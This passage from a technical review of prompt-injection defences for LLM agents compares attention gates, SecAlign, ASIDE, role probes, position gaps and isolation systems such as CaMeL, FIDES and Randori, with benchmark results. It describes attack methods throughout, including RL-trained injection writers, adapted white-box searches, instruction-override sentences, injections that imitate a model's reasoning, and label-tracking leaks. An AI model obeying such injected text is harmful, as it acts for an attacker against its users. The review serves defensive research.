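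They explain the low rates by noting that no choice of words can change the ring of an attacker's text. The attacker can still try to offset the finite attention penalty, but these two searches did not manage this in 2,000 steps.

Shilov and colleagues put more effort into breaking their own defence. In one test, they used reinforcement learning to train a Llama-3.1-8B attacker to write injections, with access only to the target's responses. They used 310 goals from InjecAgent for training and 100 others for the test. They trained separate attackers against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, a SecAlign version, a version with attention gates and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. Each attacker made about 99,000 attempts during training (1,240 steps of 80 attempts). They then tried every attacker on every target.

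| Attacker trained against | GPT-OSS-20B | With SecAlign | With attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with attention gates | 89% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% |

The highest rates in the three columns are 97, 85 and 10 per cent, so the gates did far better than SecAlign. On Llama-3.3-70B the highest rates were 99, 82 and 1 per cent. The attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded against that model in 36 per cent of cases.

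The attacker trained against the gates was not the most successful one against them. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and this attacker succeeded in only 3.2 per cent of its training attempts. On Llama-3.3-70B it never succeeded during training, so it learned nothing about how to beat the gates. The low success rates therefore reflect a lack of feedback as well as the strength of the gates.

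Results at lower reasoning effort support this reading. The rates in the table are for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. At low effort, an attacker trained against the gates succeeded in 40 per cent of its training attempts, which gave it successes to learn from, and in 36 per cent of the test cases. The gates were still clearly better than SecAlign, since the highest attack success rate against SecAlign at low effort was 82 per cent.

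For the white-box test, Shilov and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, improve an existing search method for attacking the gates over 50 versions. They selected one version and ran it on 100 cases each from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, with a limit of 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per case. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, could in theory do that many in under two minutes, though real programs run more slowly.

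| Operations needed to succeed in half the cases | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B and its SecAlign version | 2.2–2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.85–0.95 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-OSS-20B with attention gates | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ |

The gates roughly tripled the effort the attack required, whereas SecAlign barely increased it. But with the full budget on InjecAgent, the search still found a successful attack in 90 per cent of cases for the gates, compared with 95 per cent for the undefended model and 100 per cent for SecAlign. Tripling the effort matters to an attacker who targets thousands of users with different texts, but not much to one with a single valuable target. The search requires access to the model's weights.

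Adaptation made the attack much more successful. Before the 50 rounds of improvement, the original search method succeeded against the gates in 2 per cent of the InjecAgent cases with the same budget. A researcher who tested only the original method could have reported a nearly perfect defence.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the same search took so much compute that Shilov and colleagues tested only 20 cases, with 50 times the budget for each. The search succeeded in 12 cases without a defence, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates. Both defences helped, but a difference of one case is too small to show which works better.

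The paper claims greater robustness to adaptive attacks than both ASIDE and SecAlign. But its tables of adaptive results omit ASIDE, so it remains unclear how well ASIDE's rotation withstands an attacker who adapts to it.

### What the protection costs

Attack rates should be reported with a measure of usefulness, because a model that does nothing is safe from prompt injection. Whether StruQ and SecAlign appear to reduce usefulness depends on which model they are compared with. Earlier tests compared each defended model with one trained similarly but without the defence, and found little difference. Jia and colleagues instead compared the defended models with the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A judge preferred the StruQ version's answers to the original's in 21.6 per cent of cases and the SecAlign version's in 36.4 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality.

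Scores on the seven ordinary language tasks fell too, from 0.65 for the original model to 0.54 for StruQ and 0.48 for SecAlign. This comparison measures the whole drop a developer would see after retraining a good model on a small dataset, whereas the earlier one isolates the effect of the defence. Some of the drop may come from the dataset rather than the defence.

Provenance-Aware Transformers answered open-ended requests roughly as well as the original models. The judge preferred their answers in 48.8 per cent of cases for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 60.9 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B, but only 42.7 per cent for Mistral 7B. Without the first training stage, Llama's figure fell to 28.7 per cent, although its resistance to attacks hardly changed. These requests do not test whether the model can use text in ring 3.

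Shilov and colleagues found a loss of accuracy that simpler tests miss. Many prompts are few-shot, meaning they contain a few worked examples before the question. The table shows the accuracy of versions of GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Version of GPT-OSS-20B | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| SecAlign | 71.6% | 59.4% |
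| ASIDE | 71.7% | 52.1% |
| Attention gates | 72.3% | 67.2% |

Every token in these prompts had the trusted label, so the ASIDE model rotated none of them. Its lower accuracy must come from the changes fine-tuning made to its weights. The training data consisted of single questions and answers, and Shilov and colleagues suspect that the models learned habits specific to that format. For instance, Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign often answered one of the worked examples instead of the final question, and its accuracy on school mathematics with one example fell from 93.7 to 2.0 per cent. The gates, which leave the original weights unchanged, avoided this problem.

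ASIDE's most serious loss was in tool use. The version the researchers selected produced no tool output in 79 of AgentDojo's 95 tasks. In one task, it announced that it was fetching a user's TODO list and then stopped without calling the tool. It completed no tasks on AgentDyn, and its attack success rate on both benchmarks was zero. That rate does not measure separation, because an agent that cannot call tools cannot carry out an attacker's request to call one.

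Rotation itself appears to reduce task completion. When fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights on the same data, the model completed 64.2 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks without rotation and 8.4 per cent with it. One explanation is that the training examples contained no tool calls, so the model never learned to work with rotated tool output. ASIDE also struggled to read emails in this setting. Given a message about marketing videos for a property developer, it described a request about property tax credits.

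On single questions, the same ASIDE model separated instructions from data well. It followed 8.7 per cent of the SEP probes placed in the data, compared with 71.3 per cent for the original model, and its SEP utility was still 89.6 per cent. This agrees with the results of Zverev and colleagues, who tested only single exchanges. The design may need training on tool use before it can work in an agent.

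Three of the nine people who wrote Heads of Security, Kortukov, Panfilov and Samek, also worked on ASIDE, so they had good reason to treat it fairly. The team trained eight versions with rotation, and none completed more than 11 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack. Still, the team was comparing an older design with its own new one. The team also states that more varied training data might prevent SecAlign's failures.

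The gates also reduced the share of tasks the models completed when there was no attack, mainly on AgentDyn. In the most secure setting for GPT-OSS-20B, completion fell from 66.3 to 63.2 per cent on AgentDojo and from 58.3 to 41.7 per cent on AgentDyn. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent on AgentDyn but rose slightly on AgentDojo. For both models, the gates reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on AgentDojo from about 23 per cent to about 1 per cent.

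### Deployed frontier models

None of the work discussed here documents a deployed frontier model that uses role embeddings. The experiments add them to open-weight models, most with 20 billion parameters or fewer. Companies rarely publish the input layers of their closed models, so some may use role embeddings without outsiders knowing.

Deployed models are trained to rank instructions by source. Jia and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model with such training, and their hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks. Some newer models resist attacks made for other targets much better. Shilov and colleagues tested injections from attackers trained against versions of GPT-OSS-20B. None succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but the best succeeded 91 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nobody had adapted these attacks to either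 model, and the results cannot show whether the difference comes from training, architecture or filters around the model.

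## What models use internally to tell roles apart

When an assistant obeys a request in Daniel's email, attack tests do not show whether it misread the role or disregarded it. Researchers investigate this mostly with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes the state *h* at one token's position and estimates the probability that the token belongs to an instruction:

P(instruction | h) = σ(w · h + b)

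The function σ is the one in the formula for attention gates. Training on labelled examples sets the vector *w* and the number *b*, while the language model stays unchanged. Suppose states have two numbers, *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is 0. The state (1, 0.5) then gives σ(1.5), or 82 per cent, and the state (0, 1) gives σ(−1), or 27 per cent. The probe classifies the first token as instruction and the second as data. (The SEP benchmark uses the word "probe" for something else, the short tasks that it places in a prompt.)

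If a probe classifies new examples correctly, the role is readable at that layer.

### Reading the role at each layer

Zverev and colleagues trained a probe for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the pretrained model with three fine-tuned versions, one each with delimiters only, ISE and ASIDE. A probe could succeed on ordinary prompts by picking out words typical of instructions, such as "summarise", so the researchers replaced the data in half of the examples with an instruction from another example. They used 517 prompts and kept 30 per cent of the dataset for testing.

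For ISE and ASIDE, the probes classified every token correctly at the input. This follows almost directly from the designs, because a token's state there contains only its embedding and the change that marks its role. ASIDE kept the highest accuracy in every later layer, while ISE fell to about the level of the version with only delimiters. ISE's decline fits Kariyappa and Suh's hypothesis that a role signal supplied only at the input fades, although ASIDE's rotation evidently faded less than ISE's added vector.

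Probe accuracy for ISE fell but stayed well above chance. In the pretrained model and the version with delimiters, probes could also reliably separate instructions from data, but only after several layers. Ordinary models can therefore follow injected text even when probes can read its role from their internal states. However, these models' prompts put the instruction before the data, so the probes may partly have learned to tell earlier text from later text.

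Pant and colleagues also measured Llama 3.1 8B Instruct layer by layer to support an assumption of their inseparability theorem. They took 300 system prompts from public collections, mostly of leaked prompts, and 300 user messages from a chat dataset. They averaged the model's token states for each text, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical.

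| Layer | MMD |
|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.606 |
| 8 | 0.908 |
| 16 | 0.885 |
| 24 | 0.805 |
| 31 | 0.755 |

Pant and colleagues conclude that the model partly separates instructions from user content by layer 8 but cannot maintain that separation through to the layers that determine its decisions. Their measurement cannot distinguish the effect of role from other differences between the two groups of texts. A system prompt for a commercial assistant differs from a user's question in length, topic and tone, regardless of their roles. At the input, an ordinary model's states depend only on the tokens, so the entire distance of 0.606 there comes from differences in wording. The later distances combine such differences with any effect of role.

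The distances also do not show that the distributions overlap, which is what the theorem assumes. Suppose one group consists only of the number 0 and the other only of 0.1. They have no overlap, and an observer could always tell them apart. With the kernel that Pant and colleagues use, set to a width of 1, the distance is nevertheless small:

MMD = √(2 − 2 exp(−0.1² / 2)) ≈ 0.10

### Testing whether the label affects behaviour

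Zverev and colleagues also looked for an "instruction concept", a direction in the model's states that distinguishes instructions from other text. They trained a classifier on the middle-token states of task descriptions and their accompanying texts, using layer 15 because it gave the best accuracy. They then applied the classifier to 1,000 SEP prompts with a task injected into the data. In the version with delimiters only, the concept was active on 12 per cent of all data tokens and 39 per cent of the injected tokens. With ASIDE, it was active on 5 and 15 per cent, respectively.

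This comparison probably makes ASIDE look better than it is. Its classifier learned from accompanying texts that were already rotated, so it may partly detect the rotation, which every injected token has. The remaining 15 per cent, about one injected token in seven, is more informative because those tokens still registered as instruction even though the classifier could use the rotation as a clue.

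An intervention gives stronger evidence because it tests behaviour. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected tokens unrotated embeddings in the same kind of prompt, the ASIDE model carried out the injected task almost twice as often. Nothing else changed, so removing the rotation must have caused the increase. But the model also carried out some injected tasks with the rotation in place, so the rotation does not guarantee that it treats those tokens as data.

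### Shortcuts learned in training

Training can lead a model to rely on features that merely accompany a role. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, first with GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned the model on data modelled on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The system prompts in their test described assistants with limits, such as a financial assistant that must refuse to recommend specific investments. The researchers then told the model to ignore its constraints, using a sentence added to either the user's message or the system prompt.

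A model that distinguishes the roles should comply more often when the sentence is in the system prompt. The original model did, refusing 100 per cent of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74 per cent when it came from the system. After fine-tuning, it refused 99.8 and 99.2 per cent of the time, so it had apparently learned to reject the sentence wherever it appeared.

Training against prompt injection usually puts attacks only in the data part of the input, so a model can do well by recognising attacks without distinguishing roles. Wang and colleagues therefore trained models on harmless examples and tested them on attacks. They used about 2,300 examples in which the user's text could be read either as material for the system prompt's task or as a separate request. In one, the system prompt asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical,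 and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The model should output "Hypothetical" and not answer the question.

In the tests, the system prompt told the model to grant access only to users who gave the right password. Attackers tried to extract the prompt or get access without the password. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Attack set | Original model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with swapped examples | Fine-tuned with position gap |
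|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 94 | 85 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 4 | 33 | 96 | 62 |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4 | 33 | 72 | 37 |

Training on harmless examples helped a great deal, but the fine-tuned model still failed on some easy attacks. When one user asked it to check the grammar of "Access Granted" and output the phrase if it was correct, the model output the phrase. Grammar checking resembled the tasks in the training instructions. The researchers then swapped the system and user texts in their validation examples, and the outputs hardly changed, which showed that the model was using the type of task to decide what to follow. Adding swapped examples to the training data, with answers that ignored the user's text, produced the improvement in the fourth column.

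The model trained on swapped examples relied on another shortcut. It became much easier to attack when general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the password rule. Inserting the first such sentence cut its resistance rate to one simple attack from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent. The same sentences did less harm when they came after the rule.

To exclude any effect of the sentences' meaning, Wang and colleagues inserted blank tokens instead, or changed only the rule's position numbers. In both cases, the model treated the rule less as an instruction the further it was from the start. It gave priority to the opening tokens rather than to the whole system prompt. A developer who starts an email assistant's system prompt with background about the company could therefore weaken the security rule that follows.

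Their remedy is to leave a gap in the position numbers between the system prompt and the user's text. If the last system token has number *k*, the first user token gets

k + 1 + d

instead of *k* + 1. With *k* = 7 and *d* = 512, the number is 520 instead of 8. Numbers within each part still run consecutively, so only distances across the boundary change. The application sets the gap, and no text that a user writes can remove it. But the model has to learn during fine-tuning what the gap means.

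The gap nearly doubled Llama's score on TensorTrust Extraction, but it raised the hijacking score by only 4 points and lowered the Gandalf Summarization score from 90 to 85 per cent. Gemma-2-9b-it improved from 70 to 92 per cent on extraction and from 37 to 50 per cent on hijacking. Its Gandalf scores were already 99 and 100 per cent. Fine-tuning the delimiter embeddings instead of adding the gap changed Llama's scores by at most 3 points. Models with the gap also held up better than the alternatives when extra sentences came before the rule. On ordinary password checks, Llama's accuracy was 96 to 97 per cent with the gap and 98 per cent without it.

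On the Llama tests in the table, swapped examples did as well as the gap or better. Wang and colleagues prefer the gap because additional training examples address only shortcuts that someone has already found. That concern is reasonable, but we also don't know which other shortcuts a model trained with the gap might learn.

### When wording and tags conflict

In real conversations, text in user tags usually also sounds like a user, so testing a probe on them cannot show whether it detects tags or style. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by putting the same passages of web text into system, user, tool output, reasoning and final answer tags. For each language model, they made about 1,250 sequences from 250 passages, adding filler where needed to keep positions comparable. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probes had to learn how the tags changed the model's internal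 states. They kept only probes that also identified roles in real, correctly tagged conversations.

They applied the probes to a conversation in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave advice on growing tomatoes. The probes gave the tokens of the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. Without any tags, the figure was 83 per cent. With the whole conversation inside user tags, it was again 85 per cent, and the probability that these tokens were user text was only 2 per cent.

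In a larger test with four models, Ye and colleagues took users' messages from 200 conversations and placed them first in user tags and then in tool tags, as though they had arrived in a document. The table gives the average probabilities from the probes.

| Model | In user tags: probability of "user" | In tool tags: probability of "user" | In tool tags: probability of "tool" |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
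| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tags lowered the probability of "user" by only 3 to 12 points. Text that sounds like a role has nearly the same internal representation as text with that role's tag, which Ye and colleagues call role confusion. A model may therefore represent a request like Daniel's as coming from the user because it is worded like a user's request.

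They also conclude that role boundaries disappear inside the model, which goes further than their measurements support. Each probe was trained to distinguish tags on neutral text. Style may shift the model's states strongly in the directions the probe uses, but the states could still preserve the true tag in other directions. Zverev and colleagues give some reason to think so, because their probes could separate instructions from instruction-like data in an ordinary fine-tuned model. Those probes were trained on examples in which wording and role conflicted, so they could use any remaining difference, including position.

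The probe readings predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates and 1,000 attempts against gpt-oss-20b. The attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group where the probe assigned the command the lowest probability of being user text, and 70 per cent of the time in the group with the highest. Templates that attributed the command to the user made up 24 per cent of the total, but all of the top 5 per cent when ranked by this probability.

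The relationship also held after the researchers controlled for the source that a template claimed. In their logistic regression, the coefficient on the probability was 6.01. An increase of 10 percentage points therefore multiplied the odds of success by

exp(0.1 × 6.01) ≈ 1.8

In another experiment, the injected text imitated the model's own reasoning. Rewriting the text in ordinary prose while keeping its argument reduced its average probability of being reasoning from 79 to 29 per cent. The attack success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

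Ye and colleagues treat role confusion as the cause of these successes. The evidence is suggestive, but changing the wording could also affect behaviour in other ways, for example by making a command more prominent. A cleaner test would keep the wording fixed and change the model's internal state along the direction the probe measures. ASIDE's embedding intervention keeps the wording fixed, but it tests the rotation rather than the probes' directions.

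The role probes also support the findings on position. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt at token 100. In gpt-oss-20b, the probes assigned untagged text at the start a nearly 100 per cent probability of being system text, but assigned the actual system prompt only about 5 per cent.

On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the ratio of the system and user probabilities predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUC of 0.74 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Token count alone gave an AUC of 0.59. The role probabilities explain some of the model's choices but leave many unexplained.

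### What the attention gates change

The four models in the role confusion study had no added role embeddings or attention gates. Shilov and colleagues repeated the role probes on GPT-OSS-20B with and without their attention gates, using AgentDojo tasks. Without the gates, the model's internal states often did not mark tool output as such. With them, the probes classified tool output much more accurately across the layers and assigned the injected text a lower probability of being user text.

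These results warrant the same caution as those for ASIDE's instruction concept. The gated model's probes were trained on tool text already in the untrusted channel, so they may partly detect the gates' effects on the states. Even so, the lower user probability is consistent with the gated model's better resistance to attacks.

Shilov and colleagues also examined what each attention head had learned. For a trusted token that reads earlier text, they computed

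Δ = log σ(g_trusted) − log σ(g_untrusted)

from the gates on the two kinds of source. If Δ is zero, the gates leave the balance between trusted and untrusted text unchanged. If Δ is 2.3, they multiply the ratio of trusted to untrusted attention by about ten. Most heads had a positive Δ and so turned away from untrusted text, but a minority had a negative Δ and turned towards it.

The researchers suspected that this minority helped detect injections. They gave GPT-OSS-20B emails containing injected instructions and asked it to summarise each email and flag any injection. They switched groups of gates on and off and measured how often the model sent the email the attacker wanted.

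| Active gates | Sent the attacker's email | Flagged the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only on heads that turn away from untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only on heads that turn towards untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

The minority's gates alone raised the detection rate to about two and a half times the base model's. With all gates active, the model flagged fewer injections than it did without gates, likely because the other heads pass on too little of an injected instruction for the model to report it. An application that relies on such warnings would lose most of them. The sending rates are too low and too similar to show which group of gates protects better.

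The same channel labels thus had different effects depending on which learned gates were active. ASIDE shows even more clearly that a model can encode a token's role without always acting on it. A probe can recover every token's role at the input of Llama 3.1 8B, yet the model's SEP score is 83.1 per cent. This means that, of the tasks it answered when they appeared in the instructions, it also answered about one in six when they appeared in the data. Higher probe accuracy in later layers would not rule out such a failure on the next email.

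## Isolation enforced outside the model

An application can keep Daniel's email from affecting which functions it calls by having one model choose the calls without reading the email. A second model, which has no tools, then reads the email and extracts whatever the calls need, and ordinary software passes values between the two models. Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern, and called the first model privileged and the second quarantined.

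Any guarantee then comes from the software, which has to meet four conditions:

1. The privileged model makes its decisions, such as which tools to call, without reading untrusted text.
2. Untrusted text returns from the quarantined model only as values of a restricted type, such as a date or an email address.
3. A fixed program checks each action before carrying it out.
4. Each value carries a label that records its sources, and anything computed from the value inherits the label.

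If a model did the checking, an attacker could try to manipulate it, and the guarantee would again depend on learned weights. Pant and colleagues exempt external policy engines from their theorem only if the model's internal states do not directly control the engine's decision. If a model has read the email and a program approves every well-formed call it makes, that program would not qualify for the exemption.

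### One request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) builds on Willison's pattern. Its system, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), adds labels and checks to the pattern's two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and extends it.

Suppose a user writes, "Find the address in Bob's email and send him the file." The privileged model receives this request, but not the email. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which could look like this:

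```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", email, EmailAddress)
file = get_file("report.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The first line fetches the email and stores it in a variable. The second line gives the quarantined model the question and the email, and the model has to return an email address. If the email also contains a request to forward the user's messages, the quarantined model may try to comply, but it has no tool for forwarding them. The interpreter stores the answer with a label that records its source and who may read it. The third line fetches the file, which has a similar label.

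Before running the last line, the interpreter calls a policy, a short Python function written in advance. The policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The result depends on which policy the developer chose.

A strict policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source. It blocks this call even when the email is legitimate, because the address came from the email. A more permissive policy checks whether the recipient may read the file. If only Bob and a colleague, Carol, may read it, the policy allows Bob's address and blocks an outsider's. It also allows Carol's, so the file could still go to the wrong person if the email gives a false address. If anyone may read the file, the policy allows every address.

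### What the plan guarantees

Whatever Bob's email contains, it cannot add a function call to this program, change the order of the calls or attach a different file. This is noninterference for the list of planned calls and for the arguments that don't come from the email. The email can still stop the program early, for example by containing no address, so the guarantee applies only to runs that finish. Garby and colleagues call such a guarantee termination-insensitive.

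The address has no such protection. An attacker who can write in the email may inject an instruction to return a particular address, or simply state that Bob has moved to a new one. In the second case, even a quarantined model that never follows instructions in data would return the false address, because its task was to find the address in the email.

The guarantee also weakens if the program contains branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that the quarantined model must not determine any part of the control flow. Otherwise the email's content can determine which branch runs, as in the earlier example of the cancelled meeting notice.

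In an extreme case, the branches can cover every tool. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on a banking task that asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Without reading the file, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each available tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the tool calls. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policy checks switched off.

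### Labels through an agent's run: FIDES

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES for agents that choose one tool call at a time. When a tool returns text labeled as less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still see the trusted parts of the result.

For the request about Bob, the planner's input would show that an email had arrived but would not include the body. The planner could call a quarantined model to find the address, receive the name of another variable and put that name in the call to the email tool. The software would then fill in the address and check the labels. The planner's context was trusted when it chose the call, but the address is untrusted, so the developer faces the same choice of policy as with CaMeL.

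In FIDES, the planner can also open a variable, read the text and change its plan. The software then treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks later calls that require a trusted decision. CaMeL instead fixes the program's text before any data arrives.

FIDES has a formal guarantee of explicit secrecy, which assumes a deterministic model. Explicit secrecy means that if an agent repeated exactly the actions from one run with different secret data, all public results would stay the same. It does not cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of actions. Protection against prompt injection comes from the label check on each call.

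Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last row gives the percentage of tasks for which the right calls depend on the data.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
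| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Data-dependent tasks | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

Hiding text in variables recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks. Many of those tasks use tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context, so an ordinary agent could complete them. GPT-4o, however, often struggled to use the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's score on the travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent. Some of the lost performance was therefore due to the model's limited ability rather than the security rules.

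Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES without checks and none against FIDES with checks. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks. The researchers discounted these after inspecting them, because the benchmark sometimes counts calls that a policy blocked, actions that a policy allows, or changes to text that do not affect the agent's actions. An allowed action or an altered text might still achieve what an attacker wants.

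The experiment also gave FIDES unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. A developer does not know in advance which fields attackers will target and would have to mark every field that an outsider could write to.

### Errors in label tracking

A developer can check CaMeL's policies by reading them, but the policies are only as reliable as the labels on the values they check. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into a string. If the program for Bob's request built the recipient field by inserting the extracted address into a string, the strict policy could accept an address it should block.

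A second error involves code that the interpreter skips. Suppose a program sets two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, to true. If the user's bank balance exceeds a threshold, it sets `tmp` to false. If `tmp` is still true, it sets `rich` to false. When the balance is large, the program skips this last step, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label; otherwise, `rich` becomes false. The value of `rich` therefore reveals whether the balance is large, and the program can send an email that depends on it without triggering the policy. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s. It matters only if the planner writes a program of this shape, but a proof has to cover such programs.

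CaMeL also has the privileged model write a new program when the first one fails. This retry loop runs outside the interpreter, and each attempt starts with clean labels, even though the error message may depend on data from the previous attempt. CaMeL censors these messages, which reduces the risk but gives no formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues point out that even one bit per attempt, such as whether a policy blocked the program, can reveal a whole secret over many attempts.

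Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every value has a label and every step of a computation passes labels on. They proved termination-insensitive noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a run. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, and the verification covers the interpreter that calls the model. A program can still endorse an untrusted value, but only with an explicit command that a reviewer can find.

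Randori, an agent written in this language, avoids CaMeL's retry problem by having the model test and repair its program in an artificial environment that contains no untrusted data. Only the finished program runs on the real accounts and files.

To compare Randori with CaMeL, Garby and colleagues ran both three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. They paired each task with nine attacks. Some CaMeL runs under attack did not finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

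| System | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 0 of 432 |

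The separation between planner and reader stopped nearly all attacks even without policy checks. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a call or a file that a program for the user's task would not normally include. The benchmark therefore tests the separation more than the checks, which matter mainly in the other 47 pairs.

Turning on CaMeL's checks roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. With only 16 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence intervals extend about 20 to 27 percentage points either way, so the size of the difference between Randori and CaMeL is uncertain. Part of the difference comes from endorsement, which lets Randori perform actions that CaMeL's policies forbid.

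In both of Randori's failures, the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the agent blocks this attack but cannot pay a legitimate bill. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's original evaluation had two successful injections, one in this same task. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's text-matching rule counted the quotation as a successful injection.

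### When the plan has to depend on the data

Many tasks are data dependent, including the earlier TODO list and more than 40 per cent of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents must be able to replan because their environments change, and a plan made in advance can fail even without an attack. It adds that conditional plans are not a full solution, because an attacker may be able to steer the agent into a particular branch.

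One reply is to give the planner limited information about the data. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. In FIDES, the planner can query the quarantined model about whether any of the emails requests a meeting, restrict the output to yes or no, and receive only that answer. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool.

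An outsider can trigger the event and choose its details, but a "yes" cannot contain an instruction to do something else. However, the possibilities double with each yes-or-no question. Ten answers from the data can lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 courses of action, too many for a developer to check each one easily. Costa and colleagues did not include these restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so the results for FIDES do not measure how much they help.

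Another approach is to ask the user. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extend FIDES with a planner, Prudentia, that has access to the security policies and can ask the user for endorsement. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can read the email once and declare it trusted, instead of approving ten separate calls. Before opening a variable, the planner must also explain why it needs to.

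Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to systems like FIDES. Those comparisons counted only the tasks that the protected agent completed without human approval, while the ordinary agent could take any action without it. In practice, many agents ask for approval before every consequential action. In the table, the ordinary agent follows this rule. The figures show the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that each agent, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, completed without asking.

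| Agent | Completed without human approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

When the agents could ask for approval as often as they needed, FIDES with the newer o4-mini completed 75.7 per cent of the tasks, with an average of 36.8 approvals across the benchmark. Prudentia completed 73.2 per cent with 19.2 approvals. Tracking labels therefore saves work for developers who would otherwise have a person approve every payment and message, but it is still a burden for those who would have let the agent act alone.

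Kolluri and colleagues assume in their experiments that people approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. A user may overlook an instruction in a long email, and endorsing the email admits every instruction in it. They acknowledge that frequent requests make people careless, and leave the design of the approval screen to future work.

This objection doesn't apply to tasks whose plans don't depend on the data. On WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or vote on simulated GitLab and Reddit pages, Prudentia stopped every attack and never had to ask for approval. With all four models, it also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, and usually more, probably because injected text no longer disrupted the planner.

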